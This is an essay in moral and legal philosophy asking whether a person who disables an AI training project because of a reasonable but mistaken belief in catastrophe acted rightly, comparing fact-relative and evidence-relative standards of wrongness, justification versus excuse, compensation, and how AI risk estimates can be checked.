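# Mistaken but reasonable belief in an AI emergency: is action justified by the danger or by the evidence?

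## The example case and the terms

People sometimes harm others to prevent something worse, as when a neighbour breaks down a door because smoke is coming out from under it. Law and moral philosophy both permit some acts of this kind, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about cases where the danger turns out not to have existed, for example because the smoke came from a burnt dinner. Some think only a real danger could have made the act permissible, so the neighbour did wrong, though perhaps nobody should blame them. Others think a reasonable belief in the danger was enough.

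Much of the writing on this question concerns self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) retells an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a homeowner aims a shotgun at a man on the doorstep, mistaking him for a murderer who has just escaped from the local prison. The man is the murderer's identical twin, and he wants to use the phone because his car has broken down. The same question arises on a larger scale when someone disables an AI project because they mistakenly believe it is about to cause a catastrophe.

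### The case

A company plans a training run, the long computation that gives an AI model its abilities. The actor, who might be an employee or an outsider, thinks there is a 20% chance that the run will cause a catastrophe if nobody intervenes. This figure is the actor's risk estimate. The catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. Disabling the project would halve the chance of catastrophe but do 100 units of harm to the project's staff, owners and users. The argument doesn't depend on how the actor disables it.

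A 20% chance of losing 10,000 units is an expected loss of 2,000. At 10% the expected loss is 1,000. So the actor spends 100 units, all of them other people's, to take 1,000 off the expected loss. That looks like a good bargain, and it would still look like one at a considerably lower estimate. (The lowest probability of catastrophe at which the act is permissible is its threshold.)

The actor disables the project, and the run later turns out to have been harmless. The mistake caused 100 units of harm and averted none. This doesn't by itself show that the 20% estimate was wrong, since that estimate implies that four in five such runs will be harmless.

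The averages hide something, though. Nobody in this story ever saves 1,000 units. Suppose that "halving the chance" means that disabling the project would stop half of the catastrophes that were otherwise coming. Then things can go in only three ways:

- With probability 80%, the run was harmless and the act does 100 units of harm for nothing.
- With probability 10%, the run was dangerous and disabling it works, which saves 10,000 units at a price of 100.
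- With probability 10%, the run was dangerous and the catastrophe comes anyway, with the 100 units on top.

The average is a gain of 900 units, but by the actor's own estimates the act is 90% likely to achieve nothing. The dispute is almost entirely about whether to judge the act by all of these possibilities or only by the one that turned out to be actual.

### Three standards, four variants

The usual vocabulary comes from chapter seven of the philosopher Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). His definitions, quoted in the Philosophers' Magazine essay *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, all start from the idea of an act being wrong "in the ordinary sense". Parfit never quite explains that phrase, and the essay suggests reading it as "mustn't be done".

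- **Fact-relative:** an act is wrong if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew every fact that matters morally.
- **Evidence-relative:** an act is wrong if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who believed what the available evidence gave decisive reason to believe, and who was correct in believing it.
- **Belief-relative:** an act is wrong if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense supposing that the agent's own beliefs about the facts were true.

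In the essay's example, a person snatches a sweet from a baby for amusement, not knowing that it contains poison. Taking the sweet was right given the facts, but wrong given what the person believed.

All three standards deal with mistakes about facts. Parfit adds a fourth sense of "wrong", in which an act is wrong if the agent thinks it is, but the agent's moral opinions aren't in question here. The word "available" is more troublesome. The essay distinguishes between judging someone by the evidence available and by the evidence available *to her*, and with AI the two can differ greatly because a developer may hold test results that no outsider has seen.

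Evidence can indicate a danger that isn't real, or fail to indicate one that is. *Uncertain Rights Against Defense* (van der Vossen 2016) gives the example of a person who pulls a gun on you. The person may be a killer or a performer on a film set, and your evidence may support either conclusion. We distinguish four variants of the AI case. In the table, "real danger" means that the run would have caused the catastrophe and that disabling the project prevents it.

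| Variant | Real danger? | Chance of catastrophe the evidence supports | What the actor believes | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarm | Yes | 20% | 20% | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Reasonable false alarm | No | 20% | 20% | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Baseless false alarm | No | Next to none | 20% | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
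| Lucky act | Yes | Next to none | No danger | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |

The reasonable false alarm is the original case, on the assumption that the 20% was well founded. In the baseless false alarm the actor is just as sincere, but say the evidence supported only one chance in a thousand. The expected loss is then 10 units, disabling the project takes 5 off it, and 100 units is an absurd price for that. In the lucky act, the actor disables the project out of a grudge against its owner and prevents a catastrophe by accident. (Give that actor a groundless hunch about the danger in place of the grudge, and the belief-relative verdict flips to permissible while the other two stay put.)

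One might reply that if "wrong" has three senses, the reasonable false alarm was wrong in one and fine in the other two, so there is nothing left to argue about. The legal philosopher Re'em Segev defended a related but more sophisticated position in 2012. According to Barbara Levenbook's review in Jotwell (2013), Segev holds that the objective and subjective conceptions of justification answer different questions. The ideal question is what the correct norm requires given the actual facts, and the practical question is what to do with partial information. For example, a nurse ought to encourage a patient to drink from a cup if it contains the patient's medicine, and not if it contains poison. This is true, but it doesn't help a nurse who doesn't know what is in the cup.

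Levenbook finds the moral half of this persuasive, but the extension to law less so. In any case, it is hard to avoid choosing between the two standards once other people are involved. A court has to convict or acquit, and someone has to bear the 100 units. Each decision needs a standard, though not necessarily the same one.

### Justification and excuse

Lawyers call this the distinction between justification and excuse. A justification makes an act permissible although it would normally be wrong. An excuse is a ground for not blaming someone for an act that was still wrong. In the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, the criminal-law theorist George Fletcher arranges them as steps in a sequence. A court asks whether the act violated a valid criminal prohibition, then whether the violation lacked a justification, then whether the actor is personally accountable for it. If any answer is no,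 the inquiry ends and the actor is not criminally liable. Someone who injures an attacker in necessary self-defence is not liable because the act was justified. An insane attacker is not liable because he is not personally accountable, though the attack remains wrong.

Disabling somebody else's project will nearly always violate some prohibition, so the actor needs a justification or an excuse. If the alarm was reasonable but false, the actor has at most an excuse under the fact-relative standard, but has a justification under the evidence-relative standard. Fletcher applies the fact-relative standard to mistaken self-defence, because he thinks even a reasonable belief cannot create a right to injure an innocent person. The general American rule is the opposite. According to *Justification Defenses and Mistake-of-Fact Claims*, a section of an American law treatise, a defender who genuinely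 and reasonably believes in a deadly threat has a justification, not just an excuse, even if the threat never existed.

The philosopher Marcia Baron, in *Justifications and excuses*, connects part of the disagreement to whether justification is mainly about agents or about actions. That seems fair, since it is odd to say it was fine that a harmless project was wrecked, and just as odd to tell a person who weighed good evidence properly that they should have acted differently.

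In the baseless false alarm, the action is not justified on either standard, and the excuse for it is weak. The North Dakota Legislature's *Justification – Excuse – Affirmative Defenses*, a chapter of the state's criminal code, separates justification from excuse unusually sharply for self-defence. Self-defence is justified if the danger is real, but only excused if the defendant mistakenly believed it was. The chapter also says that a negligently formed belief is no excuse for a crime that requires only negligence.

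Even people who insist on real danger disagree about the lucky act. Van der Vossen describes the fact-relative verdict as holding that such a person did nothing wrong but is culpable for a terribly irresponsible choice. Fletcher is less permissive. Suppose a doctor is about to kill a patient by injecting air into a vein, and the patient hits the doctor out of anger about the bill, suspecting nothing. Fletcher denies that the patient has a justification, because a justification is a good reason for breaking the rule and the patient did not act on that reason. According to Fletcher, most Western legal systems also require the actor to know of the justifying facts.

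### Why the label matters to other people

Justification and excuse both lead to acquittal, but the label also affects people other than the actor. *Justification versus Excuse*, from the same treatise, recounts that the drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal legislation, doubted that they could draw sensible lines between the two and judged that the distinction wasn't worth the extra complexity.

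Whether the actor is justified or only excused can affect whether a guard who catches them disabling the project may use force to stop them. Western legal systems generally allow defensive force against unlawful force, including excused force, but not against justified force. Fletcher's companion entry, *Excuse*, illustrates the difference with prisoners who break out to escape threatened violence. Guards who know about the threat have a right to stop the prisoners if it only excuses the escape, but not if it justifies it. By the same rule, if a reasonable false alarm justified the actor, the guard would be wrong to protect a harmless project, even knowing it was harmless. That result is uncomfortable, and philosophers dispute the rule that produces it.

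A colleague who helps the actor has the opposite interest. A justification extends to anyone who knows of the justifying circumstances, while an excuse covers only the person who has it. Supplying the gun for a killing in justified self-defence is no crime, but a sane person who supplies it to someone who kills under an insane delusion may be guilty of murder, even though the killer goes free. So if the mistaken actor has only an excuse, it doesn't protect the colleague.

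The staff, owners and users also want payment for what they lost. The reasons anyone owes compensation don't support a simple rule that excused actors must pay and justified ones need not. English common law once had something similar to that rule. A person who killed an opponent in a sudden fight, after retreating as far as possible, was excused, and so escaped execution but forfeited their property. A person who was justified in killing an aggressor kept their property. Modern law has dropped the forfeiture.

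### Blame and the duty to compensate

Blame is a judgement of the actor. A duty to compensate determines who should bear a loss, and it can exist even when nobody deserves blame.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to justify harming a person. Sometimes the person is liable to defensive harm, which means they have lost the right not to be harmed in order to stop a threat. A would-be murderer whose victim fights back has no complaint and no claim to compensation. In other cases the harm is the lesser evil. An engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one workman. The engineer overrides the workman's right not to be killed, which the workman never lost. Because the right survives, the good at stake has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, and many people think the victim has a claim to compensation. Homeowners,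 for example, get compensation when the state demolishes their houses to build a road, even if nobody has behaved badly.

Many of the people who bear the 100 units seem more like the workman than the murderer. A user who loses a service, for example, threatened nobody. So even when the alarm is true and the action meets all three standards, the actor or someone else may owe these people something.

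The case for compensating the developer is even stronger in the reasonable false alarm, because there was no threat for anyone to be responsible for. In *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, Rivera-López and Venezia (2024) argue that liability should depend on the facts even if permissibility sometimes depends on the evidence. If they are right, the evidence could permit the actor to disable the project without its staff losing any rights. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark (2025) holds that someone who culpably *appears* to pose a threat, such as a prankster with a realistic fake gun, keeps the right not to be harmed but loses the usual claims that come with it, including compensation. A developer that faked signs of danger for publicity might lose its claim to compensation in the same way.

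A person can also deserve blame but owe little compensation. The grudge-holder in the lucky act deserves plenty of blame, but an owner who was knowingly about to cause a catastrophe would have a weak claim to payment for the lost project.

Some legislatures have written the separation between criminal and civil liability into their criminal codes. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Justification a defense; civil remedies unaffected*, a person with a complete defence to prosecution can still be sued for the same conduct. According to the official commentary, this is because civil law sets a higher standard of conduct, so unreasonable behaviour may be enough for civil liability, while criminal liability depends on the defendant's own state of mind. North Dakota has the same general rule for both justified and excused conduct. But a later section of the same chapter gives immunity from civil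 suits to anyone who uses force "as permitted under this chapter", and it is unclear whether this covers force that is excused but not justified. If it doesn't, a mistaken defender in North Dakota can be acquitted and still have to pay damages.

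## What makes a risk estimate mistaken

In an ordinary self-defence case, anyone can check the mistake afterwards, for example by finding that the supposed attacker had no gun or that the man on the doorstep was the murderer's twin. But the actor in the AI case believed there was a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a harmless run doesn't show that this belief was false.

American health officials had to estimate the risk of a pandemic in 1976, after army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught swine flu. The virus was of the type that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, report that it killed one recruit, made thirteen others ill and may have infected up to 500. According to *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of the same book, most members of the committee that advised the government on vaccines seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic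 somewhere between 2% and 20%. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and no pandemic appeared, according to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg. That outcome did not contradict an estimate of 2% or one of 20%.

### Three ways to be wrong

Still, an estimate depends on other beliefs, and those can be false.

The actor may have a false belief about the particular system. For example, they may think the model will be able to act on the internet without supervision, when the developer has cut off its access. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a mistake of this sort in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the underlying physics well enough, but their model of the bomb neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

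The actor may instead have every detail of the system right but hold a wrong general theory of how AI causes catastrophe. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In 1976, leading experts assumed that a pandemic would follow whenever both of the flu virus's surface proteins changed. Many also expected such a change about once a decade, based on evidence that Neustadt and Fineberg call rather scanty.

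A wrong theory about AI could survive for a long time. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, leads to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They work out what a formal model would need to be useful for evaluating the arguments for it, and these requirements lead them to suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the relevant dynamics, whether or not the danger is real.

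Finally, the evidence may not support the probability. In the baseless false alarm, the actor says 20% when the evidence supports one in a thousand. An estimate can have this fault even when its conclusion is good. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, an influential analysis put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. It relied on the survival of planets and stars through natural collisions of the same kind. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later pointed out that this reasoning had a gap, because observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the laws of nature are. Their corrected figure was lower still, at less than one in a trillion. But as Ord and colleagues note, the collider had by then run for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report.

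Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that anyone has the evidence to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster could justify an estimate by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted model, or having a good record on other questions. They argue that there are no similar events and no such model, and that a good record shows little about how well someone can forecast rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who matches the first except that they never go below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better.

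Hickman's reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), defends forecasts partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Such track records help in judging how capable a system will be, but much less in judging whether a capable system will cause a catastrophe. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the evidence supports neither a 20% risk of extinction nor a one-in-a-billion risk. But their argument is about extinction in general, and an actor with test results from one particular project might have better evidence.

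An actor who takes these doubts seriously should adjust the estimate. Ord and colleagues give the formula, where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the actor's argument puts the risk at 20%, but there is an even chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 1%. The adjusted estimate is the average of the two, 10.5%. With the stakes of the example, disabling the project still looks worthwhile at that estimate. Disabling it breaks even at a risk of 2%, where halving the chance of losing 10,000 units saves an expected 100 units, the same amount that disabling the project loses.

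### What would have happened, and what might have

On the fact-relative view, whether the act is justified depends on some fact about the danger. The obvious candidate is what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Another is the objective chance of catastrophe at the time, which, like a fair coin's 50% chance of landing heads, doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or evidence.

Judging an act by its outcome and judging it by the objective chance of catastrophe can give different verdicts. Suppose the run had a 20% objective chance of causing the catastrophe but would in fact have turned out fine. If we judge by the outcome, the actor who disabled it did 100 units of harm for nothing and acted wrongly. If we judge by the chance, the act was permissible, because it did 100 units of harm but reduced the expected loss by 1,000. The verdicts are reversed for a run that had a one-in-a-thousand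 chance of causing the catastrophe but would have caused it. Disabling that run was right by the outcome, but by the chance it did 95 units more harm than it was expected to prevent.

The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks the outcome is the wrong thing to look at. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), he imagines a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads kills billions of people and tails does nothing. It is neither true that billions would die if the psychopath did this nor true that they wouldn't. So a theory based only on what would happen can't account for how wrong the act is.

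Suppose a bystander cuts the wire and nobody tosses the coin. On Hájek's view, there is no truth about how it would have landed. If the AI project was chancy in the same way, it was neither lucky nor unlucky, and judging by the outcome gives no verdict. Some philosophers reply that there is always a fact about what would have happened, even if nobody could know it. Hájek finds it mysterious what feature of the world could make such a claim true.

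Things are a little better for the outcome view if someone tosses the coin anyway and it lands tails, since most people would then say that the device would have done nothing. (Hájek has doubts even about this, because cutting the wire disturbs the surroundings, and the toss might have gone differently without it.)

Hájek prefers to judge acts by the average value of their possible consequences, weighted by their objective chances. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, draws a related distinction between what an omniscient, rational being with appropriate interests would want you to do and what you have most reason to do. Both are readings of the objective "ought", and Hare argues that they sometimes require different acts. A defender of the fact-relative view therefore has to say which reading they mean, as well as that the facts decide.

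Judging an action by the objective chance of catastrophe doesn't turn the fact-relative view into the evidence-relative one, because the actor's 20% estimate may largely reflect ignorance. Suppose the design is either dangerous, with a 50% chance of catastrophe, or harmless, with no chance of it. An actor who can't tell which might reasonably estimate 20%, but that isn't the objective chance in either case. Judging by objective chance therefore helps only an actor who was right about the design. If the design was harmless, the actor was wrong by that standard as well as by the outcome, however good the evidence looked.

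### The test that a shutdown removes

While the project is still going ahead, "this run will cause a catastrophe" is a prediction that people can check by waiting. Once the actor has disabled the project, the claim is about what would have happened, and, as Hájek observes, there is no later moment when claims of that kind are proved right or wrong. To the extent that the shutdown works, everyone should expect no catastrophe in the following year, whether the project was deadly or harmless. The prediction behind the 1976 swine flu vaccinations was easier to check, because officials vaccinated 40 million of some 200 million Americans and a pandemic could still have appeared among the other 160 million or so.

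Investigators can still inspect the system, which is probably the best way to catch a false belief about it, such as a mistake about whether it had internet access. But in the example the actor stopped a planned run, so the model that worried them never existed. Investigators would have only the plans, the code and perhaps some earlier models.

Even a finished system can be hard to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists ways evaluations fail: they may leave out the relevant abilities, cover too few conditions, or test components separately when the danger comes from combining them. The actor could therefore be right even if an evaluation found nothing dangerous. Finding a dangerous capability wouldn't be enough to prove the actor right, because, according to the paper, establishing a catastrophe also requires an account of how the harm would spread and why the safeguards would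 fail.

Smaller accidents are another source of evidence. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a theory of disaster also predicts how often smaller disasters occur, people can check that prediction against the record. This could expose a bad general theory, though *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that inferring civilisation-scale disruption from local incidents requires further assumptions.

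The most informative evidence may come from comparable systems that nobody stopped. Suppose the actor thinks there is a 20% chance that systems of this type are dangerous, and that if they are, each has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If another developer then runs one for a year and nothing happens, the actor should lower the 20% estimate to about 11%.

Out of 100 situations like this one, the type would be dangerous in 20, and in 10 of those 20 the other developer's system would cause a catastrophe. In the other 90, the year would pass without a catastrophe, but the type would still be dangerous in 10 of them. A year without a catastrophe therefore lowers the probability that the type is dangerous from 20% to 10 in 90, or about 11%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

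| Comparable systems that ran harmlessly for a year | Probability that the type is dangerous | Probability that the next one causes a catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

With the stakes of the example, disabling the next system breaks even at a 2% risk, and the risk falls below that only after three systems have proved harmless. If a dangerous system had only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in any one year, the first harmless year would lower the 20% only to about 18%. The calculation also assumes that somebody would be around to notice the catastrophes, an assumption Tegmark and Bostrom identified as a flaw in the collider report.

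I expect any developer to find that the real disagreement is about which systems are comparable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded an AI company and so have an interest in the answer, point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They are replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that current systems are too weak to be a fair test. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that once it is able, those ideas have to work on the first try.

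In the example, this means a weak system would run harmlessly whether or not the theory is true. The chance of a quiet year is then 100% either way, and the 20% stays at 20% after any number of quiet years. Barnett and colleagues call such a theory unfalsifiable. It could still be true, but anyone who acts on it needs support other than the good behaviour of existing systems, and should say beforehand what would change their mind. Russell Alexander, a member of the 1976 committee, asked roughly this about swine flu when he asked at what point the government should switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. According to *Sencer Decides*, he got no answer.

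### Who has to prove it

Often neither side will be able to show what would have happened, and then the side with the burden of proof loses.

A developer that has to prove its project was harmless will nearly always lose, because even a reassuring safety report might be wrong. Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider, where most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the safety assessment is wrong.

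Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. An AI developer can't use that argument if the actor has described a plausible way for the project to go wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of justifying a risk estimate on whoever acts on it. They argue that a government that restricts people because of a risk estimate must be able to justify the estimate to those people, and shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It would be strange to ask less of a private person who disables someone else's project. But a person who has to prove that a catastrophe was coming will nearly always lose, even in cases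 where it was.

The amount of proof required matters as much as who has to supply it. Suppose both sides accept the 20% estimate, and a court asks whether the run would more likely than not have caused a catastrophe. The actor loses no matter who has the burden of proof, because the run was 80% likely to be harmless. If a prosecutor instead has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the run was harmless, the actor should win, since a 20% chance of catastrophe is surely a reasonable doubt. The evidence-relative standard avoids some of this trouble because it depends on what the evidence supported at the time, and messages and test results can survive a shutdown.

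There is a good case for making the actor prove that the danger was real, because the actor chose to do the harm and, by doing it, removed the best test of whether it was needed. But the developer usually holds most of the remaining evidence and could win by hiding it. A court that puts the burden on the actor should therefore also be ready to presume that any records the developer withholds would support the actor.

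## The view that only actual danger justifies

On the fact-relative view, an actor who disables a harmless AI project does wrong, however good the evidence of danger was. The philosopher Peter Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, defends a general version of this view, which he calls objectivism. It holds that whether an act is morally wrong depends entirely on how the world is, not on how it seems to the person acting. In his main example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for a lost wallet. All of Chen's evidence suggests that this will only turn on the light, but someone has wired the switch to a bomb, and flipping it kills twenty people. Objectivists think flipping it was wrong.

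Graham counts Judith Jarvis Thomson among the objectivists. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson describes a man who comes home and flips his hallway switch, as he does every evening. Through a freak series of coincidences, this causes a flash of electricity that burns his neighbour. Thomson holds that the man infringed his neighbour's right even though he was not at fault.

Objectivists don't blame Chen either. Graham thinks that if you leave a party with my jacket because it looks exactly like yours, you have violated my right to it, but my indignation would be inappropriate. He thinks this kind of blameless wrongdoing is very common, and that the bomb is only a more disastrous example.

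### The argument from rights

McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, discusses a man who sees someone pointing a gun at him and reasonably believes he is about to be shot. The other person is performing in a play, and the gun is unloaded. McMahan finds it hard to believe that killing the performer is justified. Killing the performer would clearly be wrong if the man knew the truth, and it is hard to see how a false belief about an innocent person could make it right to kill them.

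The staff of a harmless AI project are in much the same position as the performer. They threaten nobody, and they may never have heard of the evidence against them, which may be in a stranger's inbox. It would be odd if they could lose a right because of that evidence.

One reply is that rights depend on evidence. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, imagines that you walk to your car wearing someone else's jacket by mistake, find unfamiliar keys in the pocket, and go straight back to swap it. You don't seem to owe the owner anything, which is some reason to doubt that you violated the owner's rights. An objectivist can answer that you did violate them but have an excuse. Spelman suspects that morality doesn't need excuses. The law needs them because legislators can't write perfect rules, but no one has to write the rules of morality.

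The jacket is a poor test, though, because its owner got it back within minutes. If you had lost it, the owner would have a much better claim to compensation, and the people who lose 100 units in the AI case don't get them back. But even a strong claim wouldn't prove that the actor did wrong, since people can also have one after a permissible act.

In another case, most people's intuition conflicts with this view. Someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at your head and starts to squeeze the trigger. You kill them, and it turns out the chamber was empty, so you were never going to be shot. McMahan agrees that we still tend to think you were justified.

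The legal theorist Kimberly Ferzan, whose theory McMahan is discussing, explains this by holding that only a fact, the other person's culpability, can give you the right to defend yourself. Once you have the right, your mistakes about whether force is necessary, or how much, don't count against you. The person who culpably put you in that position bears the consequences of those mistakes. On this theory, a developer who knowingly risks other people's lives resembles the person with the revolver, and a careful developer whose project merely looks alarming resembles the performer.

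McMahan objects by changing the revolver case so that a villain has tricked the person holding the gun into believing that it contains a blank and that you are both volunteers in a psychology experiment. You see the same things as before, but the other person is no longer culpable, so under Ferzan's theory you are no longer justified in shooting. If the law must make clear beforehand whether you may shoot, it can't have different rules for two situations that you can't tell apart.

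### Advice and regret

Suppose the actor is about to disable the project and asks an engineer who has seen test results proving the run is harmless whether this would be wrong. The natural answer is "yes, leave it alone". It would be bizarre to answer "no, go ahead, because *you* haven't seen the results".

Graham made this argument in 2010 with a smaller example, which Spelman discusses. Phoebe has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock. It is six, but all her evidence suggests it isn't. She asks you what she is obliged to do, and you answer that she is obliged to turn on the light. If your answer is true, her obligation seems to depend on the time and not on her evidence about it.

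But your answer gives Phoebe new evidence, so the evidence-relative view also implies that she should turn on the light once she has heard it. Spelman avoids this problem by supposing that you only *think* she is obliged to turn it on and don't tell her. He sees no more reason to accept that thought than to reject it.

The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) gives a better reply by pointing out that people with incomplete information give this sort of advice too. Suppose the engineer has seen only some of the results, and they support a 1% risk instead of the actor's 20%. Disabling the project breaks even at a 2% risk, so the engineer should still say "leave it alone". This is good advice even if the run is the one in a hundred that ends in catastrophe. It seems that advisers go by the best evidence they have and that people with better evidence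 should share it, and the evidence-relative view can accept both claims.

Objectivists also appeal to what people think when they learn that they were mistaken. W. D. Ross, who later changed his mind, observed in 1930 that someone who learns all the facts will say that a different act was the right one all along. An actor who learns that the project was harmless will probably think something similar, and will regret having disabled it. The actor wishes they had acted differently, not just that circumstances had been different, and objectivism has a simple explanation for this, which is that the act was wrong.

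But people can regret an act without thinking it was wrong. Spelman describes Amanda, who sees smoke coming from a hotel room, can't open the door, and pulls the fire alarm. Someone has rigged the alarm to set off a bomb, which kills several people, though the fire would have killed nobody. Amanda might well say afterwards that she shouldn't have pulled the alarm, but she wouldn't say that she had violated a moral obligation. That sounds right, and her situation is close to the actor's.

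Even some writers sympathetic to the fact-relative view separate regret from wrongness. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, describes a man who is about to breach a levee on the governor's orders. The breach will save hundreds of townspeople but drown a farm family of three, so the farmer shoots at him. Westen is inclined to think that society could permit the farmer to shoot while fervently hoping that he misses. If so, regretting an act is fairly weak evidence that it was wrong, and the objectivist's case depends mostly on rights.

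### The legal version

The criminal-law theorist Paul Robinson reached a similar position by thinking about what criminal law is for. In *A Theory of Justification* (1975), he argued that it should deal only with harm. On his view, if an act turns out to be beneficial, or at least not harmful, there is nothing to seek retribution for. In *Competing Theories of Justification* (1996), he calls this a "deeds" theory, because justification depends on whether the deed avoided a greater harm or advanced a greater good. Under the rival "reasons" theory, it depends on the person's reasons for acting.

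Robinson argues that a deeds theory makes the rules easier for the public to learn. Ferzan notes in *Will the Real Paul Robinson Please Stand Up?* that much of his work relies on separating rules that tell citizens how to behave from rules for judging them afterwards. Suppose a court acquits the actor who disabled a harmless project. If the court says the actor was excused, it is clear that disabling harmless projects is still against the rules, but if it says the actor was justified, people may reasonably conclude that the rules allow it.

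This is a real advantage, but it depends on the court giving its reasons, because the public learns neither lesson from a jury's bare verdict of "not guilty."

### The verdicts on the four variants

On this view, acting on the true alarm is justified and acting on either false alarm is wrong. But whoever acts on the reasonable false alarm has a good excuse, so nobody should blame or punish them.

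Graham also accepts that Chen would have deserved blame for *not* flipping the switch, since she believed that flipping it would help Gomez and have no downside. By the same reasoning, an actor who has strong evidence of a catastrophe and can't be bothered to act may deserve blame, even though leaving a harmless project alone was the right thing to do. These judgments don't contradict each other, but they mean that, on this view, we learn very little about how a person behaved from knowing that the act was "wrong".

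Even someone who is right about the danger may not be justified in acting on this view. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, in work that Westen discusses, points out that if every fact counts, a defender nearly always had some milder option. With perfect aim, you could have hit the attacker's bullet in mid-air instead of killing the attacker. In the AI case, perhaps one sentence to the right manager would have stopped the run without doing any harm. If so, on a strict fact-relative view, disabling the project was unnecessary and therefore wrong, even though nobody could have known what to say or to whom.

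Westen replies that we should judge necessity by what was likely to work when the person acted, using everything society knows by the time of the trial. McMahan makes a similar point with an example from *Star Trek*, where Mr Spock can disable an attacker harmlessly with a special grip. If it turned out that humans could always have done this, we wouldn't conclude that past acts of self-defence were unnecessary.

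This concession is sensible, but if likelihood can settle whether there was a milder option, we need a reason why it can't also settle whether there was a danger. Ferzan offers one for cases where the other person is culpable, which is that it is fair for that person to bear the consequences of the defender's mistakes. That reason doesn't apply to the project's users, who are not culpable and lose their service either way.

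### Preventing a catastrophe by accident

The fact-relative view also implies that someone acts justifiably if they disable a project out of a grudge and happen to prevent a catastrophe. Many people find this hard to accept.

An English court rejected a similar verdict in *R v Dadson* (1850). Dadson, a constable guarding a wood, saw a man called Waters leaving with stolen timber, called on him to stop, and shot him in the leg when he ran. A constable could lawfully shoot a fleeing felon, but stealing wood was a felony only for someone with previous convictions. Waters had them, but the court held that Dadson was not justified because he didn't know this when he fired. Westen doubts that any theorist can document another real case like it.

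George Fletcher answered Robinson's article in the same volume of the *UCLA Law Review*, in *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason*. He argues that people can't claim a reason they didn't act on, as with the patient who hits the murderous doctor over the bill. Suppose someone jumps from a window to crush you, and you are saved by an umbrella you happened to open because of the rain. Steinhoff adds that hardly anyone would say you defended yourself. Westen replies that lawyers can give "self-defence" a technical meaning.

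Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, suggests a stricter test, under which an act is justified only if there is an undefeated reason for it and the actor would have had an excuse if that reason had been missing. Suppose that only a real danger supplies the reason. The true alarm then passes, because if the project had been harmless, the actor would have made a reasonable mistake. The lucky act fails, because a grudge is no excuse for wrecking a harmless project. The reasonable false alarm also fails, because there was no danger. So one can hold that actual danger is necessary for justification but not sufficient, because the actor's state of mind also matters.

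Westen defends Robinson's side by asking what crime we should convict the lucky person of. In his example closest to the AI case, Jack maliciously sets fire to Jane's cornfield without knowing that a forest fire is approaching. The burnt field acts as a firebreak and saves the nearby town. If firefighters had burned the field for that purpose, the town would have treated them as heroes. Westen thinks a court can still convict Jack of *attempted* arson, because he did everything he thought was needed to commit arson. In the same way, it could convict the person with the grudge of attempting to damage a harmless project.

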